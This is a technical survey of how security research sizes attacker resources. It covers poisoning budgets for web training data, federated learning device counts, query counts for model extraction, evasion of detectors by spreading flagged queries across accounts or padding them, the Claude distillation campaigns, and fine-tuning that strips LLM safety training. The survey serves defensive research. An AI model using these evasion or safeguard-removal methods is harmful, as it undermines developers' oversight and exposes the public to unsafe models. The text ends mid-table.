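The type of poison also affects p. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while triggers followed by gibberish survived in 1.2%. The figure of 250 documents comes from a gibberish backdoor, so if a developer rewrote all its web text, an attacker would need about 15 million attempts to place that many.

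Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). The Wikipedia figure is an actual amount, but the 0.13% is a ceiling that an attacker would reach only by trying every page in the archive. An attacker who tries 190,000 pages places about 250 documents, however large the archive is.

They also tried automated advertising, which lets anyone with money put content on other people's pages, but it failed. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, because a browser normally fetches the advertisement only when a person opens the page. They then loaded 10,000 pages the way a browser does, and still none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser. The second factor in the product is therefore zero, and an attacker could not place a single document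 by this route, however many advertisements they could afford.

### From a share of devices to a number of devices

In federated learning, the training data stays on the devices of many participants. A central server sends the current model to some of them, and each device trains it briefly on its own data and returns the changes. The server then combines these changes into the next version. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word this way. An attacker has to control devices, and papers usually give the share it controls as a percentage.

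*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) converted those percentages into device counts for attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. Earlier papers on these attacks assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of the devices, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so the attacker would need to control up to about 250 million devices under the first assumption and 500 million under the second.

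| Share of devices | Who assumes it | Devices out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Earlier papers on defences, at most | 500 million |
| 25% | Earlier papers on attacks, at most | 250 million |
| 0.1% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, if the attacker only alters the data on a device | 1 million |
| 0.01% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, if the attacker also alters what the device sends back | 100,000 |

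The earlier percentages looked harmless because the experiments had only 50 to 100 participants, so 20% meant 10 to 20 machines. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so an attacker would spend over $6 billion on 250 million phones before breaking into any of them. Taking over other people's phones avoids the purchase, but the attacker then has to stay hidden from security software and keep up with changes to the app. The researchers add that anyone who managed this could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach 10% or more of the devices, but could probably control the server too and would not need the devices.

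The two limits at the bottom of the table differ because altering data requires only ordinary use of the phone, whereas changing what the phone sends back requires breaking into its software. Both limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, and nobody has measured them on real attackers. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gives them unusual knowledge of such systems but also an interest in the answer. The paper also assumes that the operator can keep out fake devices. If it cannot, an attacker may not need a phone for each participant.

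Whether compromising 0.01% of devices is enough depends partly on how many devices the server selects in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues say large systems are safe because most rounds include no compromised device. In their experiments, the server selected 25 to 50 devices per round. With 50, about 0.5% of rounds would include at least one compromised device. But they also mention that real systems may select up to 5,000, which would raise that figure to about 39%. If the server simply averages what it receives, one device can ruin the round by sending an enormous change. Even at their own settings, the damage without a defence is uncertain. For a model that reads handwritten characters, they report a loss of ten percentage points of accuracy in the introduction but about two in the results section, for the same share of compromised devices.

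The server can remove most of this uncertainty with a simple defence, capping the size of each device's contribution. The cap limits how much each of the attacker's 100,000 phones can change the model. With it in place, the strongest attacks at the realistic shares lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point on all three datasets tested.

### What practitioners report about access

The studies so far estimate what an outsider could reach in a few well-known datasets and systems, but most organisations train on their own data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the people who build these organisations' models. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered an anonymous 43-question questionnaire about one project each, and 201 completed it. The questions covered who could access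 the training data, the model and its outputs, how much of the data came from public sources, how large the dataset was and how many queries an outsider could send.

Outsiders rarely had direct access to training data. About 71.6% of participants said that outsiders had none, and 6.6% said that the data was publicly accessible. Outsiders may still have influenced the closed data, because an organisation can gather a dataset from the open web and then restrict access to it. Among participants whose data was closed to outsiders, just under half used no public data, while 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources.

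Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions in research papers. In one literature survey, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data in 13 of 16 poisoning papers, and more than that in the other three. The share was also 10–30% in 20 of 32 backdoor papers. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners reported that 10–30% of their data came from public sources. About 30% used no public data, another 20% used some but less than 10%, and up to 30% got more than 30% of their data from public sources.

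The survey question asked about public origin, which is only an upper bound on what one attacker can alter, so even that last group's answers don't show that the research assumptions are sometimes fair. A company that took all its images from LAION-400M would have answered 100%, though an attacker with $1,000 could at the time have bought control of about 0.05% of them. Treating the public share as the attacker's share would overestimate the attacker's share by a factor of about 2,000 in this case. The papers' 10–30% is therefore probably even less realistic than the survey suggests.

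The training sets were often modest. No single size dominated, but sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples appeared in several of the most common answers, as did sets of 100,000 to 100 million. In a set of 100,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.25%, but in a set of 1,000 they make up a quarter, a larger share than most of these organisations take from any public source. An attacker may therefore be unable to place that many poisoned examples in a small company's training set, even though the same number would be a tiny fraction of a large language model's training data.

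Participants' answers about queries clustered at the extremes. Outsiders could not query 36.5% of the systems at all, while they could send fewer than 100 queries to about 16% and an unlimited number to another 16%. Only 4.8% of participants allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, yet the attacks in 8 of 11 papers on creating adversarial examples through queries alone needed a number in that range. Attacks in 25 of 40 papers on model extraction needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and 12% of participants set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes impractical numbers of queries. The mismatch is smaller than these percentages suggest, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. In total, about 24% of the systems allowed at least 1,000 queries.

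These findings depend on what practitioners know and choose to report. Grosse and colleagues warn that the survey covers only the channels participants were aware of, so the real exposure may be greater. For example, someone who has never heard of expired domains will not report them. The survey also lacks usable answers on how well organisations check incoming data, and such checks would reduce the exposure. A quarter of participants skipped at least one of the four main questions about access. Most participants worked in Europe or North America, and the researchers put the margin of error at around six percentage points.

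Of the participants, 48.1% said that they fine-tune models from third parties. Their answers about training data cover only the data they added themselves. An attacker who poisoned the original model's training data would not need access to the data the participants added.

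## Counting queries to a deployed model

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on its own servers, so an outsider who wants to copy or fool the model has to send inputs and receive answers, as customers do. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the number of queries as the main measure of what such an attacker can do.

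Query counts are also convenient because they do not depend on the speed of a researcher's computer and make attacks easy to rank. The first attack that created adversarial examples from a model's decisions alone needed over 100,000 queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that later work cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

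Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare copying a model by querying it to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, in which the attacker picks texts and sees them encrypted. They judge such an attack by the number of queries and the amount of computation it uses. An attacker with a customer account can query the model at any time until the provider stops answering, whereas Matsui's attacker on DES had to wait for the victim to encrypt something.

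An attacker's query budget depends on the provider's prices, rate limits and monitoring. When Debenedetti and colleagues wrote, Twitter let each user post up to 2,400 times a day. If a model checked every post, one account would need three weeks to send it 50,000 inputs and nearly six years to send 5 million. Monitoring can end an attack much sooner. For example, Oliynyk and colleagues cite a defence that can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, budgets ranged across systems from no queries to an unlimited number.

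### Queries used to train a copy

In most research on model stealing, the attacker sends inputs to the target model, records its outputs and trains a second model on the pairs. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour and analysed the 47 on image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and the most common range was 10,000 to 50,000. Only a small fraction used fewer than 1,000.

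Oliynyk and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes confuse the number of queries an attack needs with the attacker's query budget, and published figures often measure neither. Many are the largest number of queries the researchers sent, although the copied model may have stopped improving long before. Attacks that use real images are also limited by the number of images the researchers have. The most popular dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images, so a figure of 50,000 queries may reflect the size of the dataset more than how hard the model is to copy.

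Attackers who have no real pictures can generate artificial ones, but these attacks usually take millions of queries, at least 100 for every picture in the target's training set. For a target trained on CIFAR-10, 100 per picture comes to 5 million. By comparison, most attacks with up to 50,000 queries use between 0.01 and 1 per training picture. Given the limits on real systems, Oliynyk and colleagues do not consider attacks that rely on artificial pictures a practical threat to models with complex tasks.

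Raw counts also don't reflect how hard the target is to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest dividing the number of queries by the size of the target's training set, or by its number of parameters, as earlier work proposed. Both ratios help, but neither makes counts comparable across all targets. When Carlini and colleagues recovered the parameters of small networks, the same method needed 24 queries per parameter for a network with 25,120 parameters and 334 per parameter for one with 420. An outside attacker may also not know the target's training set size or parameter count.

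Attacks that receive a probability for every category produce better copies than attacks that receive only the name of the most likely one, so 10,000 queries of the first type help an attacker more. An attacker who starts from a pretrained model may also do better with the same queries than one who starts from nothing, but most of the papers do not report which they did.

The largest omission from a query count is the cost of making the copy. Some researchers who attacked commercial services reported what they paid for the queries. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that this price excludes training the copy and searching for a suitable design and settings. If 50,000 answers cost $50 and the attacker trains 30 versions of the copy before one works, the query bill is still $50, whether each training run takes a minute on a laptop or a week on a hundred processors.

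### Queries that raise an alarm

When researchers minimise the total number of queries, they implicitly assume that every query costs the same. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for models that guard something, such as a social network's filter for indecent pictures. An attacker can upload holiday photographs all day. A picture that the filter flags as indecent may cost the attacker the account. They propose the formula

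cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the model classifies as bad, c_0 is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. They tested five existing attacks on an image classifier and found that at least half of the queries were of the flagged kind, and up to 84% for one attack.

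"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" takes its title from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. Suppose the smallest alteration that gets a picture past a filter lies on a scale of 1,000 steps. An attacker who halves the range each time finds it in about 10 queries, and the filter flags about five of them. An attacker who starts at the heavily altered end and moves back one step at a time needs about 500 queries on average, but only the last one is flagged. Each query costs c_0, and each flagged query costs an additional c_flagged. If c_0 is one unit and c_flagged is 10, the first search costs 60 units and the second 510. If c_flagged is 1,000, they cost 5,010 and 1,500.

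Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks along these lines and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for an attack called OPT, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686, but its unflagged queries rose about 350-fold, from under 5,000 to roughly 1.7 million. By their formula, the redesigned OPT is cheaper than the original if a flagged query costs at least 390 times as much as an unflagged one. However, another attack, HopSkipJump, already needed only 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged. The redesigned OPT is cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than 6,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

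Nobody outside the platforms knows how many ordinary queries one flagged query is equivalent to. Debenedetti and colleagues made what they call an educated guess of 1,000 to 10,000, based on published rules. Meta blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations, while users could put up to 1,000 photos in one album. Within the estimated range, either OPT or HopSkipJump could have the lower weighted query count.

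Redesigning another attack, RayS, gave a clearer advantage. Against a commercial detector of indecent images, the original needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the new version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. If each account could make seven flagged queries before being banned, the original would take 25 accounts and the new version 12. Comparing only total queries would therefore make the original look like the greater threat when it isn't. The account numbers are hypothetical, because the detector was a paid service that expects indecent images and charges the same for every image.

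*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalises the approach to any ratio between the two costs, so that an attacker can minimise total cost instead of flagged queries alone. It also reports better results than the earlier redesigned attacks. For threat models, this means that researchers should report both total and flagged queries, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, so that readers can insert the costs of their own system.

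Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender. This argument is stronger if the defender links the attacker's accounts. Seventy-nine flagged pictures from one account stand out, but the same number spread across twelve accounts may not.

Eykholt and colleagues also show that a defender can detect an attack from the similarity of successive queries, even if no single query looks suspicious. They ran the Square attack against a small image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials and took 72 queries on average. A detector that compared each input with the previous 50 caught the attack in 87 of the 100 trials, after about 22 queries.

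An attacker can put harmless queries between the suspicious ones until the earlier suspicious queries drop out of the detector's history. Eykholt and colleagues report that almost every attack succeeded with more than 35 rounds of harmless queries in each gap. For an attack with about 15 rounds of probing, these harmless queries add at least 500 to the original 72. An attacker who does not know the length of the detector's history cannot calculate the total beforehand. A defender can also compare queries across all accounts. When the researchers ran one such detector on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, it raised no false alarms, although a real service would receive far more traffic.

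### Few queries and a long computation

A trained copy rarely matches its target exactly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the best copy agreed with the target only 93.4% of the time, even though the attacker had the target's complete training data and settings. Exact extraction, which aims to recover the parameters themselves, is the clearest example of how counting queries can miss the main difficulty of an attack.

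The method of Carlini and colleagues works on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As the network's input changes, its output follows straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can use queries near a bend to find the ratios between that neuron's weights. These queries do not directly show on which side of the bend the neuron is active, so the attacker still has to find one plus or minus sign per neuron.

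The number of queries needed to find the signs grows only linearly, but in the general case Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of n neurons has 2^n combinations, about a million for 20 neurons and a billion for 30. Some networks whose layers get narrower allow a shortcut. The team used about 370,000 queries to extract a network with 4,020 parameters and about 3 million to extract one with 100,480 parameters and a single hidden layer. The second extraction took under an hour. Adding ten neurons to a layer might make the search a thousand times longer, which nobody could tell from the query counts alone.

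*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with a separate test of each neuron. According to Foerster and colleagues, the work for one layer with this method grows as s × n × d³, where s is the number of times the attacker repeats the test and d is the larger of n and the number of inputs to the network. Doubling both n and d multiplies the work by 16, whereas doubling n in the exhaustive search squares the number of combinations.

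Foerster and colleagues put the methods into one program and timed them. In one case, they recovered the second layer (420 parameters) of a network with 40 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Finding the signs took 193.5 seconds with the exhaustive search, 3.5 seconds with the method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, and 0.3 seconds with their own refinement. Finding the weight ratios took about 28 seconds with all three methods, so the share of time spent on signs fell from 87% to 1%. For layers of 30 neurons, they estimated roughly 5.4 million seconds, or two months, for the exhaustive search, compared with half a second for their own method.

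Canales-Martínez and colleagues had demonstrated their method on a network with about 1.2 million parameters, but they timed only the recovery of the signs, which took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. Once that step was fast, finding the weight ratios became the bottleneck, and it gets much harder in deeper layers. The table shows Foerster and colleagues' measurements on networks that classify handwritten digits. Every row is for a layer with 272 parameters, and the times exclude a step that makes the recovered numbers more precise.

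| Hidden layers in the network | Layer recovered | Queries | Time for the weight ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second | 192,000 | 19 seconds |
| 8 | Second | 527,000 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | Second | 9.7 million | 31 minutes |
| 3 | Third | 44 million | 19 hours |
| 8 | Fourth | Not reported | Unfinished after 36 hours |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of queries increases about 230-fold and the time about 3,600-fold. The time also depends heavily on chance. Foerster and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random starting points. Recovering the second layer took 8 minutes for one and 77 minutes for the other, although the slower recovery needed only 1.6 times as many queries.

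These experimenters ran the target on their own machines and could query it hundreds of times a second. On a hosted model that allowed 2,400 queries a day, the 44 million queries in the fourth row would take 50 years, and the 19 hours of computation would hardly matter. Which resource limits the attacker therefore depends on where the model runs. If the model is hidden inside an app on the attacker's own phone, computation is more likely to be the limit.

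Exact extraction also requires more access than attackers usually have. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's design, can send any input and receives the output as an unrounded number. If the model returns only a label, there is again an imbalance between queries and time. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) describes a method by Chen and colleagues for this case that needs a polynomial number of queries but exponential running time.

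Depth remains a problem even for attackers with more than query access. The attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) had access to the target's internal activity and parameters, yet it recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest artificial ReLU network tested. The paper reports label requests and this privileged access separately. A single count would have made the attack look like one any customer could carry out.

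### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Companies that want another firm's capabilities do not need its exact parameters. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

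| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Coding and tool use |
| Total | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | |

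The average is about 670 exchanges per account, but the differences are large. If Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic also describes one reseller of access that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The number of accounts is therefore weak evidence of how many the companies needed.

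The exchanges are equally hard to compare with the counts in academic experiments, because responses can carry different amounts of information. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total and only three times the usual upper figure for copying an image classifier. A label that picks one of ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits, while some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. Other DeepSeek exchanges used Claude to grade answers, which may have produced little more than a score each. Anthropic's post does not give the length of Claude's responses or the figures needed to calculate queries per parameter or per training example.

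The case also differs from the attacks on picture filters, where the risk of detection comes from individual queries. Anthropic says that a typical prompt may seem benign on its own and that it recognised the campaigns by volume, repetition and coordination between accounts. The risk that a query adds therefore depends on all the others the attacker has sent. Ten more requests may be safe for a new customer but expose a network that has already sent a million.

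A count of exchanges does not show how many of the answers went into training or how good the resulting models would have been without them. It therefore cannot establish Anthropic's claim that the three companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. In an earlier study cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models to imitate ChatGPT. The copies picked up its style but remained well behind in factual accuracy. However, the three campaigns concentrated on a few skills, and Oliynyk and colleagues also cite evidence from image classifiers that copying only part of a model's abilities gives better results for the same number of queries.

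There is also disagreement about what counts as an attack. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins, and Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, which AI companies apply to their own models. Fortune described the accusation as one of breaking corporate law, while Anthropic's post refers to violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms, but it has an interest in the outcome and outsiders cannot check the logs. Even if every figure is correct, a large number of queries alone would not distinguish a company copying the model from a big customer.

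### Making users pay for answers in computation

A provider can also require computation for each query. In a proof-of-work scheme, the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives the answer. For example, it might have to find a number that, after a fixed scrambling calculation, gives a result starting with 20 zeros in binary. The only known way to find one is to try numbers, about a million on average, while the provider can check the solution with a single calculation. Every query then requires a minimum amount of processor time, so a query count converts directly into a compute requirement.

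If the puzzle for each query takes one second on one processor core, a customer who sends 100 queries a day needs less than two minutes of core time a day. An attacker needs about 14 hours for 50,000 queries and 58 days for 5 million. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) proposed adjusting the difficulty to how much information the queries reveal about the model. Ordinary customers would get easy puzzles, while someone whose queries look designed to copy the model would get harder ones.

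Attackers can shorten the delay by solving puzzles for different queries in parallel. At one second per puzzle, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account would have taken 185 days on one core but less than two days on 100 cores, and a company that trains language models has far more than 100. To slow such a company down, the provider would need puzzles hundreds or thousands of times harder, which ordinary customers would not tolerate. The defence would therefore depend on telling attackers from ordinary customers by their queries.

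## Examples and compute needed to fine-tune a released model

Account bans and proof-of-work puzzles do not affect an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights. This attacker needs examples and computation to fine-tune the model.

Fine-tuning a released model can take much less compute than training it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports using about 15,600 GPU-hours to train a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip used to train most models.) Each of the paper's longest attempts to undo such a model's safeguards took 34 GPU-hours, on slightly newer chips.

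Some researchers therefore look for ways to make harmful fine-tuning require more data or compute. To judge whether a defence does this, they need to know how much data or compute the released model saves the attacker. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed one measure for attackers with little data and another for attackers with plenty.

### Data saved and compute saved

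Both measures compare the released model with a randomly initialised one, which has the same design but random parameters. If a harmful task is as hard to teach to the released model as to the random one, the release gives the attacker no advantage. Henderson and colleagues call a released model self-destructing if it has this property and still works well on the tasks its developer wants to allow.

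When data is scarce, they fix the number of examples, n, and measure how much better the released model performs:

E_data(n) = max M(f(θ, D_n)) − max M(f(θ_r, D_n))

Here θ stands for the released model's parameters, θ_r for random parameters, and D_n for a set of n examples of the harmful task. An adaptation procedure f is one way of training the model, including settings such as the learning rate. M is the resulting model's score, and each maximum is the best score over F, the set of procedures the attacker can try. The size of F roughly represents the attacker's budget.

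Suppose an attacker has 100 examples and enough compute for three training runs from each starting point. The runs from the released model reach accuracies of 71%, 78% and 74%, and the runs from random weights reach 55%, 61% and 58%. E_data(100) is the difference between the best results, 78 − 61 = 17 percentage points. If a defence lowers the released model's best result to 60%, E_data(100) falls to −1, and the attacker gains nothing by starting from the released model.

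With 100,000 examples, both models might reach 90%. E_data would be zero without any defence, but the released model would get there with less training. For this case, Henderson and colleagues fix the performance, p, and measure the compute saved:

E_compute(p) = C(F, θ_r, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the compute an attacker spends trying procedures from F until one produces a model that reaches p. Suppose reaching 90% takes 400 GPU-hours starting from the random model and 10 starting from the released one. The release then saves the attacker 390 GPU-hours. A defence that raises the 10 GPU-hours to 100 makes the attack take ten times as much compute, but the released model still saves the attacker 300 GPU-hours, so the attacker will still choose it.

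C covers the whole search, so failed runs count. Ten GPU-hours could be one long run, or ten short runs where only the last succeeded. Henderson and colleagues allow C to be measured in FLOP, training steps, settings tried or hours, but there is no fixed conversion rate between these units.

Both formulas measure an advantage rather than a requirement. A value of zero means the released model does not help the attacker, who may still succeed without it.

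### A task that ten examples could teach

Henderson and colleagues tested the data measure on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying each person's profession but resist fine-tuning to identify their gender. They chose gender as an example of personal information that a hostile government might extract from text.

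In each of 50,000 rounds, the defence simulates the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model to identify gender. It then adjusts the original model so that this fine-tuning works less well, while also training it to identify professions.

A randomly initialised model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from just 10 of the original biographies, presumably because of words such as "he" and "her". A pretrained model could therefore do better by less than 10 percentage points, which left little advantage for the defence to remove. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task harder.

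An attacker with the original biographies would have needed only 10 examples to reach 90% accuracy, even against a perfect defence that reduced E_data to zero. Such a defence can remove the benefit of pretraining, but it cannot make the task itself harder.

On the altered biographies, each simulated attacker ran 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and layers trained. The researchers repeated this search with six random seeds and different subsets of the data. The defended model did almost exactly as badly as a random one, however many examples the attackers used. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for this protection, although the attackers trained for up to 1,000 steps. An older defence, which removes information about gender without rehearsing the fine-tuning, made no apparent difference.

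These attackers used more than n labeled examples, so n understates an attacker's total data requirement. They trained on n examples but compared their 50 trials on the entire evaluation set, which is also labeled. A real attacker with only 10 labeled biographies would have to hold some of them back to choose the best trial. Henderson and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker this advantage, which makes the defence's success more convincing.

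The study left compute costs to future work, so its experiment could not have shown whether an attacker with plenty of biographies could train past the defence in a few minutes.

### What a training step costs

For large language models, starting from random weights is rarely a realistic alternative, because the attacker would have to repeat the pretraining. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the cost of fine-tuning a finished model until it stops refusing with the cost of taking a pretrained model that has had no safety training and teaching it to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

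| Training | Length | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks that train all parameters | 195–250 steps | 0.67–1.08 |
| Earlier attacks that use LoRA | 2,000–2,500 steps | 0.38–0.43 |
| Supervised attacks by Feng and colleagues | 500 steps | 1.00–1.83 |
| Reinforcement-learning attacks by Feng and colleagues | 100 steps | 1.33–1.83 |
| Instruction tuning of a pretrained model | 940,000 to 5 million examples | 500–2,560 |

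LoRA freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, typically 1–2% as many. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Feng and colleagues report that instruction tuning takes 270 to 1,400 times as many GPU-hours as their attacks. Both figures are based on their longest attack, which took 1.83 GPU-hours. Using the shortest, which took 1.00, would raise the upper figure to 2,560. The table also mixes four types of chip. The upper figure uses the 2,560 GPU-hours needed to instruction-tune a model with 13 billion parameters on older chips, while the attacks were on models with at most 8 billion parameters, on newer chips. The ratios are therefore rough, but differences between chips are too small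 to explain a gap of several hundredfold.

The comparison also excludes pretraining. The attacker gets the pretrained model for free in both cases, and would need thousands more GPU-hours if none were available.

Feng and colleagues describe an attacker who has enough compute to fine-tune a model but not to instruction-tune a pretrained one. By their figures, this description covers any attacker with between about 2 and just under 500 GPU-hours. A defence that holds against an attacker with 2 GPU-hours may still fail against one with 50.

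The table shows why the number of steps is a poor measure of compute. Feng and colleagues say that full-parameter supervised attacks usually take 250 steps or fewer, but the LoRA attacks take about ten times as many steps and less time. A step is one update of the parameters, and the compute it needs depends on the method, batch size and example length. On the same chips and the same 3-billion-parameter model, a supervised step took about 7 seconds of GPU time and a reinforcement-learning step took about 48, because the model first had to write four answers to each of 32 questions. A defence that withstands 500 steps has therefore withstood about one GPU-hour of the supervised attack or nearly seven GPU-hours of the reinforcement-learning attack.

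The same problem affects the count of examples. Both attacks used 4,000 harmful questions, but the supervised one also needed a harmful answer to each. The reinforcement-learning attack needed no answers because its scoring model had already been trained on a large collection of questions and answers that other people had gathered. A threat model that gives the attacker "4,000 examples" should specify whether those examples include answers and which ready-made models the attacker can use.

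### Removing refusals and supplying knowledge

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves its knowledge largely intact, so an attacker may need very few examples to undo the training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to undo its safety training.

Larger models do not seem to need more examples. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, with LoRA and 30 trials. The model scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, a test that rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These experiments were preliminary and covered only two large models.

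O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions that stand in for dangerous biology, so an attacker who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to supply it.

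The researchers attacked these models by fine-tuning them on scientific texts about the missing subjects. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred.

The apparent size of this attack depends on the unit. The collection holds 24,453 documents, which the researchers list as 80,000 examples, presumably because they split long documents to fit the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. Training on all the examples twice, in batches of 16, takes 10,000 steps and 34 GPU-hours and covers 305 million tokens.

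O'Brien and colleagues also collected attack sizes from ten earlier studies. The table shows three of these studies. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced a defence called TAR. The other two are a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. The last column is the product of the two before it.

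| Study | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

O'Brien and colleagues ran 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but processed only 2.5 times as many examples. Łucki and colleagues ran the second-most steps but processed the fewest examples. The example counts for the earlier studies, found by multiplying batch size by steps, are upper limits, because O'Brien and colleagues list each study's largest batch and largest number of steps separately, and these may come from different runs. They add that some of the runs, including those of Qi and colleagues, lasted much longer than a successful attack needed, so the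 table can overstate what an attack requires, as many published query counts can.

An attacker who has a relevant document may not need to train the missing knowledge into the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful content, prevented this. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt. The researchers point out that a model adds little in such cases, because the attacker could just read the passage.

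### Why the learning rate can matter more than the number of steps

In most common training methods, each step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate or less. Suppose a defended model keeps refusing until a certain parameter has moved by 0.005. At a learning rate of 0.000001, this takes at least 5,000 steps, but at a rate 50 times higher, 100 steps may be enough. With the same data, number of steps and GPU-hours, the defence would pass a 1,000-step test at the lower rate and fail one at the higher rate.

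Real models have billions of parameters that change together, and sometimes extra training steps do not help the attacker at all. Henderson and colleagues describe their defence as an attempt to place the model in a poor local optimum for the harmful task, where no small change to the parameters improves performance on that task. An attacker who takes small steps can stay stuck there indefinitely, but larger steps may move the model out at once. According to Wang and colleagues, models defended in this way remain vulnerable to large learning rates and to larger amounts of harmful data.

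The attacker cannot raise the learning rate without limit, because high rates also damage the abilities that made the model worth attacking. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 4,000 examples at three learning rates and also attacked it with reinforcement learning. Each supervised attack took 1.5 GPU-hours, and the reinforcement-learning attack took 1.67.

| Attack | Harmful answers | Score on school mathematics | Score on difficult harmful questions |
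|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
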